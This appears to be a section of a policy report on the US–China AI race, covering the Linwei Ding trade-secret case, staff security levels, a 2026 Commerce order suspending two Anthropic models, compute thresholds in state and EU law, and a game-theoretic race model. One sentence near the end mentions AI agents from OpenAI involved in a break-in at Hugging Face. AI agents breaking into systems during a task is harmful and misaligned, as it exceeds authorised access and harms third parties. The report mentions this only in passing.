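The most prominent prosecution for stealing AI secrets is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. From May 2022 until the following spring, he uploaded confidential files from Google's network to his personal cloud account. In December 2023, shortly before he resigned, he downloaded them to his own computer. The files came to more than 2,000 pages, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* (2026). They described Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of chips into one supercomputer.

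A Chinese start-up called Rongshu offered Ding the job of chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, to build systems for training large models. In one document, Zhisuan wrote of Google's computing platform that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Prosecutors said that while Ding was in China promoting the company, an intern used his identity card to make it look as if he was at work.

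A jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors hadn't proved that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stood. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, which was above the standard range of zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. In October the State Department sanctioned his business network of five Chinese entities, according to Hess (2026), *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

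The case is weak evidence of how quickly training methods leak, because Ding took designs for computing systems, and Zhisuan would have needed thousands of chips to use them. It is better evidence of how little the law deters. Prosecutors had thousands of pages to show the jury and still obtained less than a year in prison. An engineer who remembered a training method and described it to a new employer would leave far less evidence.

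### Controls on staff

Companies can vet people before hiring them. The third of the five levels for methods includes screening new staff, and the fifth requires government clearance or something equivalent for the most sensitive work. Vetting would probably not have stopped Ding, because Google hired him in 2019, three years before he began uploading files. Monitoring had a better chance of stopping him, since the third level also includes software that blocks confidential files from leaving the network and flags unusual behaviour, such as a year of uploads to a personal account.

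Companies can also divide their research into compartments, so that no employee knows everything. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider this the central principle for protecting methods, because it limits the damage even if a foreign agency gets its own recruit hired. At the second level, teams share sensitive work only with colleagues who need it. At the third, each compartment has a codeword, a list of approved people and its own confidentiality agreement. At the fifth, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

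Compartments hinder AI research because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. A coding assistant that can read a company's whole codebase may also breach compartments by showing an engineer work they aren't allowed to see, so the fourth level bans assistants that run on outside computers.

A non-compete clause, which bars employees from joining a rival for a set period, protects ideas better than a confidentiality agreement because a former employer can easily find out where somebody works but rarely what they tell their new colleagues. A ban of six months or a year might also last longer than many secrets do. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in California, where most non-compete clauses are void. Companies there have to rely on confidentiality agreements, trade-secret lawsuits and paying people enough to stay.

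The government could use deemed-export rules to control who learns a method. If the Commerce Department listed certain training methods as controlled technology, a laboratory could need a licence before it let a foreign researcher work on them. But the rules don't apply to permanent residents of the United States, so they wouldn't have covered Ding, who became one in 2021, a year before he started taking files.

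### What stricter secrecy would cost

The burden rises steeply with the level of protection. The first two levels for methods are mostly good practice that any careful company would follow. Employees notice the restrictions from the third level, where, for instance, they can't use their own devices for research. The fourth adds limits on foreign travel, a duty to report personal relationships, compulsory holidays to expose irregularities, and a rule that remote work be done only from approved places. The fifth may require researchers to live on site. Most specialists with intelligence backgrounds considered the strictest physical measures essential against hostile states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that the measures were worth the money.

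As a rough estimate from the table above, if better security doubled the life of a secret from four months to eight, the lead would grow by about 1.6 months at 3-fold efficiency growth. That gain comes once, whereas slower research shortens the lead every year. The 10% slowdown that Aschenbrenner supposed would shorten it by about half a month a year, cancelling the gain after about three years. A slowdown of a third would cancel it in one. Moderate measures are therefore easier to justify than severe ones, although a rival that mostly copies would slow down along with the leader, so the leader would lose less of its lead.

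Rules that single out foreign researchers also mostly burden people who stay. If such a rule had covered the 100 Chinese-origin researchers followed from 2019, it would have burdened the 87 who stayed in order to restrain the other 13, some of whom may not have gone to China. Researchers have strong reasons to stay, since Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones, according to Qian, and have too few chips for them to try many ideas.

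A few returnees matter a great deal. Yang Zhilin runs Moonshot, and Yao Shunyu is Tencent's chief AI scientist. But American companies also gain from the movement of researchers, which still runs mainly from China to the United States. If nationality rules discouraged Chinese researchers from coming, American laboratories would lose many of their future staff, and Chinese laboratories would find it easier to recruit.

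### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the United States tried a rule based on nationality at a frontier laboratory, though to prevent misuse rather than to protect secrets. In a letter on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not separate out foreign nationals in time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

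The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that, as the company understood it, officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Baran's *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Amazon executives and reviewers at the National Security Agency had raised the concern. Anthropic replied that the technique had turned up only a few minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models could find. The order had stopped Anthropic's sales, so the company had an interest in playing down the danger, but more than 100 cybersecurity researchers also objected because the ban kept them from using the models for defence.

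The order's legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The department also counted use of a model over the internet as an export, although it had published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not one. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers. In November the department made a similar change to its position on rented chips.

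On 26 June the department exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, a group of "trusted partners" and the partners' foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. On 30 June, after 18 days, it withdrew the restrictions on both models, and Anthropic said it would start restoring Fable 5 the next day. In return, the company had agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use, and work with the government on how it releases models. The department kept the right to reimpose the licence requirements if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

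Because the order was rushed, part of the disruption was avoidable. A company that had already checked its users' nationality could have cut off only foreign users. Lawyers now advise AI developers to consider such checks, for example in Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. If companies adopt them, future orders will be easier to obey, and the government may be more willing to issue one.

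Better preparation would not have fixed the order's main flaw, which was that it banned by nationality. The ban covered both a Canadian bank and a Chinese intelligence officer, but not an American criminal. For the exemption of 26 June, officials instead chose organisations they trusted and let in their foreign staff too. That is closer to vetting, and it suggests that the department itself found nationality a poor guide to risk.

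A nationality rule meant to protect secrets can immediately stop a foreign engineer from using a model, but it can't remove what the engineer learned while building it. Excluding such engineers would keep them from the next discovery, but would also give them a reason to take what they already know to a competitor.

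## Whether compute thresholds still find the most capable models

The order of June 2026 named two models. A general law can't name every model it should cover, because most of them don't exist yet. Legislators need a feature that identifies the most capable models in advance, and those in the European Union and three American states chose training compute.

### Why legislators count compute

When a developer books chips for a training run, it knows roughly how much compute the run will use. Reaching 10^26 FLOP takes about 30,000 H100s running for more than three months at 40% of peak speed. A regulator can ask about such a run before the model exists, but it cannot test capabilities until there is a model to test.

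Compute is hard to fake. To pass off a large training run as a small one, a company would have to hide the chips, the electricity bill and the data-centre contract. Gupta and Reddie oppose thresholds, but they point out that intent and use are hard to measure, while compute leaves a trail through supply chains, licences and reports. The measurement is still rough, because *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that companies don't always track the exact compute they use.

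Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the best-known case for thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They accepted that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk and argued that regulators should use it only as a first filter. A developer whose model crossed the threshold would have to notify the government and test the model, and the precautions required would depend on the results.

Sara Hooker, who then led the AI developer Cohere's research lab, rejected compute thresholds even as a first filter. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and called fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that nearly every major AI rule assumes that bigger pre-training runs drive progress. A first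 filter is useful only if it rarely misses the models it is meant to catch. There was little evidence on this in 2024, but there is more now.

### The rules at the end of 2026

| Law | Threshold | Status | Company size |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Duties have applied since August 2025 | No revenue test |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Most duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue |
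| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Most duties only above $500 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 | More than 10^26 | Takes effect 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 2028 | Most duties only above $500 million |

Sources disagree about when California's law took effect, but National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) confirms that it is already in force. The Illinois dates come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

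The three state laws count the same kinds of compute. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, for example, adds up the compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. This removes one of the older objections to thresholds, that they ignore post-training. The EU AI Act also counts compute cumulatively, and its preamble includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data.

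A large company above the compute threshold must publish a safety framework, report on each new model and tell the state about serious incidents. The framework has to define the capabilities it would treat as dangerous, so the states have built roughly the two-stage system that Heim and Koessler wanted, except that companies write the second stage themselves. Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit. A smaller company above the threshold has to do much less, and its report can be little more than a list of release date, languages and intended uses.

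The European threshold works differently because it creates a presumption that both regulators and companies can challenge. A developer can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, according to Maldonado's Center for Data Innovation article, *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. The European AI Office can also designate a model below the threshold.

The US federal government has no binding compute threshold. A bipartisan House draft, the Great American AI Act, would set one at 10^26. The executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme and left it to the director of the National Security Agency to define a frontier model, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*.

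### Which models the lines have caught

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that, as of May 2026, Epoch AI had counted only three models above 10^26 FLOP (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The table compares some of these with models below the line. The figures for the last two models are Epoch AI's rough estimates, and the Claude 3.7 figure comes from the law review article *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026).

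| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above the state line? | Above the EU line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 5×10^26 | yes | yes |
| GPT-4.5 | more than 10^26 | yes | yes |
| Claude 3.7 | just under 10^26 | no | yes |
| GPT-5 | 6.6×10^25 | no | yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.2×10^24 | no | no |

The state laws' compute threshold does a poor job of identifying the most capable models. xAI made two of the three models above it, but no xAI model set any of the thirteen record scores on Epoch AI's index between September 2024 and June 2026. GPT-5, which no Chinese model matched for about eight months, probably falls below the threshold. The European threshold does better but still misses Kimi K2 Thinking, which came within 2 or 3 points of Grok 4 on the index.

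When a compute threshold misses a model, the developer can avoid reporting duties for that model even if the law covers the company. OpenAI counts as a large frontier developer because it trained GPT-4.5, but the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires incident reports only for models above the threshold and merely encourages them for others. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, the Act would not require OpenAI to report a serious incident involving GPT-5.

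Compute thresholds may work better in future. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs with GPT-6, and Mondaq cites a projection of about 30 models above 10^26 by 2027. The true count in May was also probably higher than three, because Epoch AI can count only models whose training compute it can estimate, and the leading companies no longer publish that figure. Developers know whether their own models have crossed the threshold.

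### Capability that the count leaves out

Compute spent on running a model, or inference, doesn't count toward the thresholds. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing regimes and finds that none attaches a duty to inference. Yet a developer can make a model more capable by using more compute for inference. If a model solves a hard problem one time in ten and a program can check the answers, 22 attempts give it a 90% chance of at least one correct solution. The user pays 22 times as much to run the model, but the training compute doesn't change. Reasoning models also use extra inference compute to improve a single answer.

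A company that starts from another developer's open-weight model also appears to count only the compute it adds, because New York defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to cross the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* puts ordinary fine-tuning at typically under 1% of pre-training compute. Large-scale reinforcement learning uses far more, but the company still doesn't have to repeat the original training run.

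Distillation has the same effect, since the compute that trained the teacher model doesn't count toward the student's total. By the estimate in an earlier section, training on the answers that Alibaba allegedly collected from Claude would take about 1.8×10^23 FLOP, or 0.2% of the state threshold. The first version of New York's RAISE Act covered models distilled from a frontier model. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the March 2026 amendment removed that clause. The amendment came only weeks after OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had made their accusations of distillation. CSIS defends the change because developers may find other ways to make small, powerful models, which a clause about distillation would miss. That is a reason to broaden the clause rather than remove it.

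### How fast a capability falls below a line

Efficiency gains erode any fixed threshold even if nobody uses these shortcuts. Suppose a capability needs 10^26 FLOP today, and the compute it needs falls by a factor r each year. It drops below 10^25 after

years = log 10 / log r

The table applies this to three published rates. Its last two columns show how far a threshold would have to fall in two years to keep catching models of the same capability, and what a run at that threshold would cost. The costs are based on a Center for a New American Security estimate, quoted in *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, that a 10^26 run cost about $155 million in 2024.

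| Yearly gain | Source | Time to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 | Threshold needed after two years | Cost of a run at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.1 years | 1.1×10^25 | $17 million |
| 6-fold | Epoch AI, 2025 | 1.3 years | 2.8×10^24 | $4.3 million |
| 60-fold | MIRI, December 2025 | under 7 months | 2.8×10^22 | $43,000 |

The rates differ so much partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues' rate covers only pre-training, while Epoch AI's later one also includes better post-training. MIRI's measures how little compute a later model needs to match a score that a leading model has reached. A follower can draw on published methods, better data and the leading model's outputs, so MIRI's rate includes much of what distillation adds.

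The catch-up rate also depends heavily on which model is being matched. Kimi K2 Thinking nearly matched Grok 4 after four months with about a 120th of the compute. Extended over a year, that would be a gain of more than a million-fold, an absurd rate of progress that mostly reflects how badly Grok 4 used its compute. The 60-fold figure is less extreme but could be distorted in the same way. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* uses a slower rate, a doubling every 16 months, which would give the EU threshold more than four years.

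A legislator worried about a student laboratory building a dangerous model from scratch should probably use the 3-fold or 6-fold rate. One worried about a well-funded follower copying the leader should plan for a faster rate, though 60-fold may be too pessimistic.

### When the first model slips through

*The Closing Window* (2026) gives two conditions for training compute thresholds to work. Training advanced models must require large clusters that governments monitor, and models below the threshold must not be dangerous. The second condition eventually fails at any of these rates, because the compute needed to reach a given capability keeps falling. Whether the threshold still covers the first model with a new capability depends on whether leads come from scale or secrets.

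If frontier leads come from scale, the largest training run, or one nearly as large, will be the first to produce a given capability. A fixed compute threshold would then give the government fairly good warning. Later models can match the capability with less compute than the threshold, which is the access effect described earlier, but by then the government has seen it in a model it regulates and has had some time to prepare.

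If leads come from secrets, a company with better methods can get there first with a smaller run. How much better they must be is easy to work out. A developer whose methods are m times as efficient as those behind the largest run can match that run with 1/m of its compute, so it stays below the threshold when

m > largest run / threshold

With Grok 4 as the largest run, m has to exceed 5 for a model to stay under the state laws' threshold and 50 to stay under the EU's. The 4-fold advantage in the first section's example would be too small for either. Any advantage in Aschenbrenner's range of 10 to 100 would be enough for the state threshold, but only those above 50 would be enough for the EU's.

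The margin grows as the largest runs grow. If they become five times larger in a year and the thresholds don't change, a developer would need a 25-fold advantage to stay under the state threshold. Amodei also points out that companies with better methods usually use the savings to train a more capable model, which keeps their runs large. The law would therefore miss the first model only if its developer had a big secret and also chose a small run. OpenAI seems to have done something like this with GPT-5, but we can't tell from one example how common it will be.

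### Moving the line

To update the threshold, legislators would first have to decide whether to lower or raise it. They must lower it to keep catching models with a given capability, but raise it to keep regulating only the leaders, because more companies cross a fixed line every year. Mondaq cites a projection of more than 200 models above 10^26 by 2030. LawAI, a legal research group, warned California that a threshold can be too high and too low at the same time.

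Lowering the compute threshold works for a while. If training efficiency improves 6-fold a year, the threshold after two years would catch runs costing about $4 million, which many start-ups can afford. If it improves 60-fold a year, the threshold would catch runs costing $43,000, and no agency could supervise everyone able to pay that. Political resistance would come well before then. In October 2026 the investor David Sacks claimed that Anthropic had written a draft federal bill with a threshold of 10^25 operations, and complained that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). His post is the only source for the claim.

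Raising the compute threshold suits those who think governments should use the months before a capability spreads and then adapt. Regulators would watch the newest models and stop applying the requirements to older ones. The original RAISE Act would have done some of this automatically, because it covered only models whose compute also cost more than $100 million. The Center for a New American Security projected that a 10^26 FLOP training run would cost only $31 million by 2029, so $100 million would then buy about 3.2×10^26 FLOP. New York dropped the cost test in the same amendment as the clause on distillation.

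Updating compute thresholds is slow in America. California's technology department must recommend new definitions every year, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), but only the legislature can adopt them. New York's new AI office will make its first recommendations in 2028. If efficiency grows 6-fold a year, a threshold that takes a year to update will be six times too high by the time it changes. The European Commission can change its threshold without a new act of parliament, and the AI Act lists better algorithms and hardware as reasons to do so.

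### Testing capabilities instead

Maldonado wants Congress to have CAISI write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and revise it regularly. She objects that compute thresholds burden harmless models and miss risky ones. Missing risky models is the more serious problem, because a dangerous model below the threshold is exempt from every requirement, while a small company that accidentally crosses a state's threshold only has to publish a short report.

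A capability test addresses what legislators care about, and it works whether leads come from chips or secrets, but it is hard to write into law. An early draft of SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered models of "similar general capability" to those above its threshold. ITIF's *California’s Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts* (2024) called this condition largely unintelligible because the bill defined none of its terms. Results also vary between tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro was two months behind the American frontier on one set of tests and eight months behind on another, so whether the law covered a company could depend on which set the regulator picked.

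Capability thresholds are also circular, because somebody has to test a model to find out whether the law requires testing it. Compute is still the easiest way to choose which models to test first. For that reason, the EU's combination of the two seems the most sensible of the current designs. It uses compute for ordinary cases, but can also cover a model below the compute threshold or exempt one above it on the basis of capability. This depends on the AI Office noticing a model like Kimi K2 Thinking without any filing from the developer.

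### Regulating the company

A proposal published by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) would regulate the large companies that develop the most powerful models instead of the models themselves. American regulators already treat banks and insurers this way because their products change too fast to regulate one by one. Ball, who co-wrote the proposal and has since joined OpenAI, argues that companies now update their models almost weekly, so individual models may stop being stable enough to regulate. Rules for a company could cover everything it builds, including models it uses only internally, along with its security and research practices.

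The state laws have a $500 million revenue test, but they still depend on compute. As Carnegie Endowment explained when California passed SB 53, most duties apply only to companies that pass both the revenue and compute tests, and only to those companies' models above the compute threshold. Removing the limit on which models are covered would bring in GPT-5 without any argument about how much compute OpenAI used. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) still lists which companies the law should cover among California's open choices.

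A law could also use spending as a trigger instead of revenue. A Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, would cover a developer that spent more than $5 million of compute on one model and more than $100 million on all its models in the previous year. CSIS thinks this could cover a company like DeepSeek, whose $6 million run depended on hundreds of experiments. Counting all of a developer's research compute would have a similar effect. If GPT-5's final run took about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute, the share Epoch AI estimated for 2024, the company-wide total would be around 6.6×10^26 FLOP, well above the states' threshold. If Kimi K2 Thinking's final run took 12% of its developer's compute, the share Epoch AI estimated for MiniMax, the total would be about 3.5×10^25 FLOP, above the EU's threshold but below the states'.

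Company rules therefore handle secrets better than model thresholds do, as long as finding the secret was expensive. Barnett's estimate that eight chips could have been enough for half of a set of published methods is a reason to doubt that this condition holds. A small company that found an important method cheaply, or built on someone else's open weights, would escape rules based on revenue or spending as well as those based on training compute.

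For those cases, governments can fall back on testing models that are already public. CAISI and AISI tested Kimi K3's hacking ability in the month it was announced, and they didn't need a threshold to know it was worth testing. But Moonshot released the weights that same month, so the results could help defenders prepare but could not be used to restrict access to the model.

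## How long a lead lasts and how hard rivals race

A government can test models, patch software or negotiate only while the leader is still ahead. How long a lead lasts depends on what it consists of, because chips, secrets and a head start over copiers lose their value at very different speeds. A smaller lead may also make companies less careful, since a company with a rival close behind has more reason to skip precautions.

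### How each kind of lead shrinks

A lead in chips shrinks as rivals buy, rent or build their own. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, according to an Institute for Progress estimate cited in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. Even if China's compute grew twice as fast as America's, China would need four years to catch up. For now the gap in chip production is widening, since Huawei's output is on course to shrink relative to Nvidia's. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog post on Astral Codex Ten, reports that China itself expects to need ten years to catch up in chip production.

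A lead in computing power lasts only if the leader keeps buying chips. Computing performance per dollar rises by about half each year, so in two years a rival could match $1 billion of today's chips for about $440 million. The computing power used in training runs also grows 5-fold a year. If American companies stopped buying chips while Chinese companies kept up that pace, a 16-fold American advantage would disappear in 21 months.

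A lead built on secrets usually shrinks faster than one built on scale, as DeepSeek's quick response to OpenAI's o1 showed. ChinaTalk describes how secrets leak commercially when contractors sell the newest training tasks and datasets to frontier laboratories at a premium, then sell them more widely and far more cheaply some months later. A follower that waits gets much of the same material without spying. The leader keeps this part of its lead only by finding new methods as fast as the old ones spread.

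If rivals can learn from a finished model's answers, the lead lasts as long as the copying takes. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic put the American lead at six to nine months and said it could have been 12 to 18 months without this copying, known as distillation. ChinaTalk gives similar figures of six to seven months now and 13 to 14 if Chinese developers couldn't follow so closely. Both estimates imply that following cuts the lead by about half. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the issue because it loses sales to the copies, and ChinaTalk relies mainly on the Institute for Progress, which had little evidence to calibrate its estimate.

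### When AI models do the research

These speeds could change if AI models take over much of the work of improving AI. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that progress had been "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. That shift would make chips more valuable for research.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published by the research group Forethought, estimates that one leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, and that this may make its research about 1.9 times as fast. The gain in speed is smaller than the advantage in chips because researchers can't always work on every part of a problem at once. If the leader's methods improve 3-fold a year, a follower working at the slower speed would improve 1.8-fold. With no leaks, this difference would add a little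 over two months to the lead each year. If the leader's methods improve 10-fold a year, it would add a little over three.

The effect on secrets could go either way, because models that help the leader find methods faster can also help rivals rediscover them faster. If efficiency now grows 3-fold a year and secrets last four months, the leader has a 1.4-fold advantage in methods, worth 1.6 months. If growth rose to 10-fold and secrets lasted only two months, the advantage would be 1.5-fold but worth just 1.2 months. The lead would be shorter in months, even though the leader's models would be no less far ahead in capability.

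Copying might also speed up, since the leader's customers can use its models for their own research, as SenseTime and Alibaba did with Claude. A company can delay this by keeping new models private. ChinaTalk thinks Anthropic and OpenAI often do so for months, so it adds two months to its estimate of the American lead.

There are reasons to doubt that the acceleration is already widening leads. Amodei relies on what AI companies report about their own work. According to Parrack, OpenAI, which has some of the strongest models, lost weeks to months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. The measured gap between American and Chinese models did not clearly grow until the autumn, when new chip rules and defences against distillation also arrived, and these could explain the growth too. The newsletter ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* lists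 the idea of a short, decisive window among seven assumptions it considers unfounded, and points out that Amodei had published a similar two-scenario argument in January 2025.

### A model of a race

In "The Free World Must Prevail", part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner argued that "every month of lead will matter for safety too" because a tight race would force both sides to drop their caution. Anthropic makes the same argument for a large American lead, which would also benefit its business. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had already modelled the idea mathematically.

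"Racing to the Precipice" models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

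Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The second team can let the leader win, or it can cut its own safety just below s − Δ and overtake. Its expected values are:

letting the leader win: s × (1 − e)

overtaking: s − Δ

Overtaking pays if s − Δ is greater than s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader can therefore take precautions only up to

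s = Δ / e

(or s = 1, if Δ is larger than e). Beyond that point, it would tempt the second team to race.

If enmity is 0.5 and the gap is 0.2, the leader's safety level is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6 instead, the second team would race, because it would get about 0.4 by overtaking and 0.3 by letting the leader win. Doubling the gap to 0.4 raises the leader's safety level to 0.8 and cuts the chance of disaster to 20%, a third of what it was.

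Raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 would undo that gain, because 0.4 / 1 is 0.4 again. In this model, lower enmity helps as much as a longer lead, and governments can pursue it without holding anyone back. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

In the formula, sharing discoveries can lower safety by shrinking the leader's gap and raise it by reducing enmity. If the leader publishes its methods and the gap shrinks from 0.4 to 0.2, the chance of disaster triples. But if publishing also reduces enmity from 0.5 to 0.25, safety stays at 0.8. Whether openness makes a race more dangerous therefore depends on how much it reduces enmity, which the model provides no way to estimate.

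### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues' most surprising result concerns information. They compare the case above with one in which each team knows only its own capability and one in which no team knows even that. In the last case, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, where μ is the highest capability a team can have. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The cost is ε extra risk in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, with n teams. The two balance when

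s = μ / (e × n)

The table gives the chance of disaster from the paper's three solutions, with μ set to 1.

| What teams know | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% | 60% |
| Only their own | 56% | 67% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 67% |

In the model, disaster is always least likely when teams know no one's capability, including their own. A team that knows a rival is close can see that a small cut in safety will win the race, and a team that knows it is weak can see that it can win only by taking risks. Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the inputs. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and μ at 2, the chance of disaster is 33% in the first case and 42% in the second.

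The two explanations of American leads correspond roughly to those two cases. Rivals can estimate each other's data centres, so a lead built on chips is fairly public. A lead built on secrets stays hidden until the company releases an AI model. The theoretical model gives no general reason to prefer one case over the other, and total ignorance isn't an option for governments that test each other's AI models and publish the scores.

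### What the model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out uncertain information, teams that dislike some rivals more than others, and races that unfold step by step. Readers commenting under *ai arms race* on the forum LessWrong suggest adding a government regulator, and note that a team needs some safety to build a system that works. In the formula, precautions only slow a team down, but OpenAI's months of pauses and cancelled plans suggest that too few precautions can slow it down as well. A company that understood this would choose more safety than Δ/e out of self-interest.

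How hard rivals race depends partly on whether they expect a single winner. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the Biden administration's chip controls came partly from a belief that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence would gain irreversible dominance. Anthropic instead expects a continuing contest with no finish line. If Anthropic is right, losing one round does less harm, so teams have less reason to take risks to win it. But they would be tempted to take those risks again with every new model.

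The formula also treats the gap as fixed while the teams choose, but a real follower can narrow it by copying the leader. A company that depends on distilling the leader's models gains little by overtaking, because it would then have no better models to distill.

The evidence from 2026 only partly fits the model. In the model, weaker teams choose less safety when each team knows only its own capability. This matches Anthropic's report that only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. But the most serious accident of 2026, the break-in at Hugging Face, involved agents from OpenAI, one of the leaders. Competition among American companies, which are much closer in capability to each other than to Chinese laboratories, may explain the accident better than the gap between the countries.

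### What a six-month pause would cost

Amodei thinks calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers, but he thinks today's models can. In a passage that Qian quotes, he says any slowdown within democracies should last no longer than their lead over China, since Chinese projects that didn't slow down would otherwise pull ahead. In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, he had called the argument that China would jump ahead if America slowed down "absolutely correct".

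Amodei's limit is the race model's result at an enmity of 1, where the leader can spend exactly its lead on safety (s = Δ). At an enmity of 0.5, the leader could spend twice its lead, because the second team would also prefer a safe defeat to a reckless win. Amodei therefore assumes the worst about the rival, which is prudent but not the only reasonable assumption.

How much a pause shrinks a lead also depends on the source of the lead. Suppose all American companies stop training and research for six months while Chinese developers continue, and efficiency grows 3-fold a year and effective compute 15-fold. The table shows the lead that American companies would have if they then resumed using all their chips and methods.

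| What the lead rests on | Before the pause | After the pause |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold advantage in chips, with purchases continuing | 10 months | 10 months |
| The same, but American companies buy no chips during the pause | 10 months | just under 7 months |
| Secrets that rivals adopt after 15 months | 6 months | just under 4 months |
| Secrets that rivals adopt after 4 months | under 2 months | none |

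If the leading company pauses, its stock of chips keeps its value as long as the company keeps adding to it, but its secrets go on leaking and no new ones replace them. A lead in secrets also takes longer to rebuild. A company that still has ten times as many chips as its rivals can use them in its next training run, but one whose secrets have leaked has to make new discoveries, and a rival that kept doing its own research might already have made some of them.

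But even the chip leader goes through a dangerous period. At the end of the pause, its best model is six months older than it would have been. If the next model takes three months to train, Chinese models could come within a month of the leader's best before the gap widens again. A government that fears a sudden attack or a decisive breakthrough would worry more about that moment than about the average gap over the long run.

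ChinaTalk concludes that companies could slow down, by limiting their compute or their use of AI in research, and give up only part of their lead. Its own figures support this for moderate limits but not for severe ones. If a 16-fold compute advantage gives a 13-month lead, each halving of American compute shortens that lead by a little over three months. Copying already shortens it by six or seven months, so one halving would leave about half of the measured lead, and a second would use up nearly all of it.

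ChinaTalk's other option is to hold finished models back longer for testing. Chinese developers would then wait longer for new models to learn from, so the gap might hold steady or even widen. But delaying releases doesn't slow capability growth inside the companies, so it does little about accidents during training.

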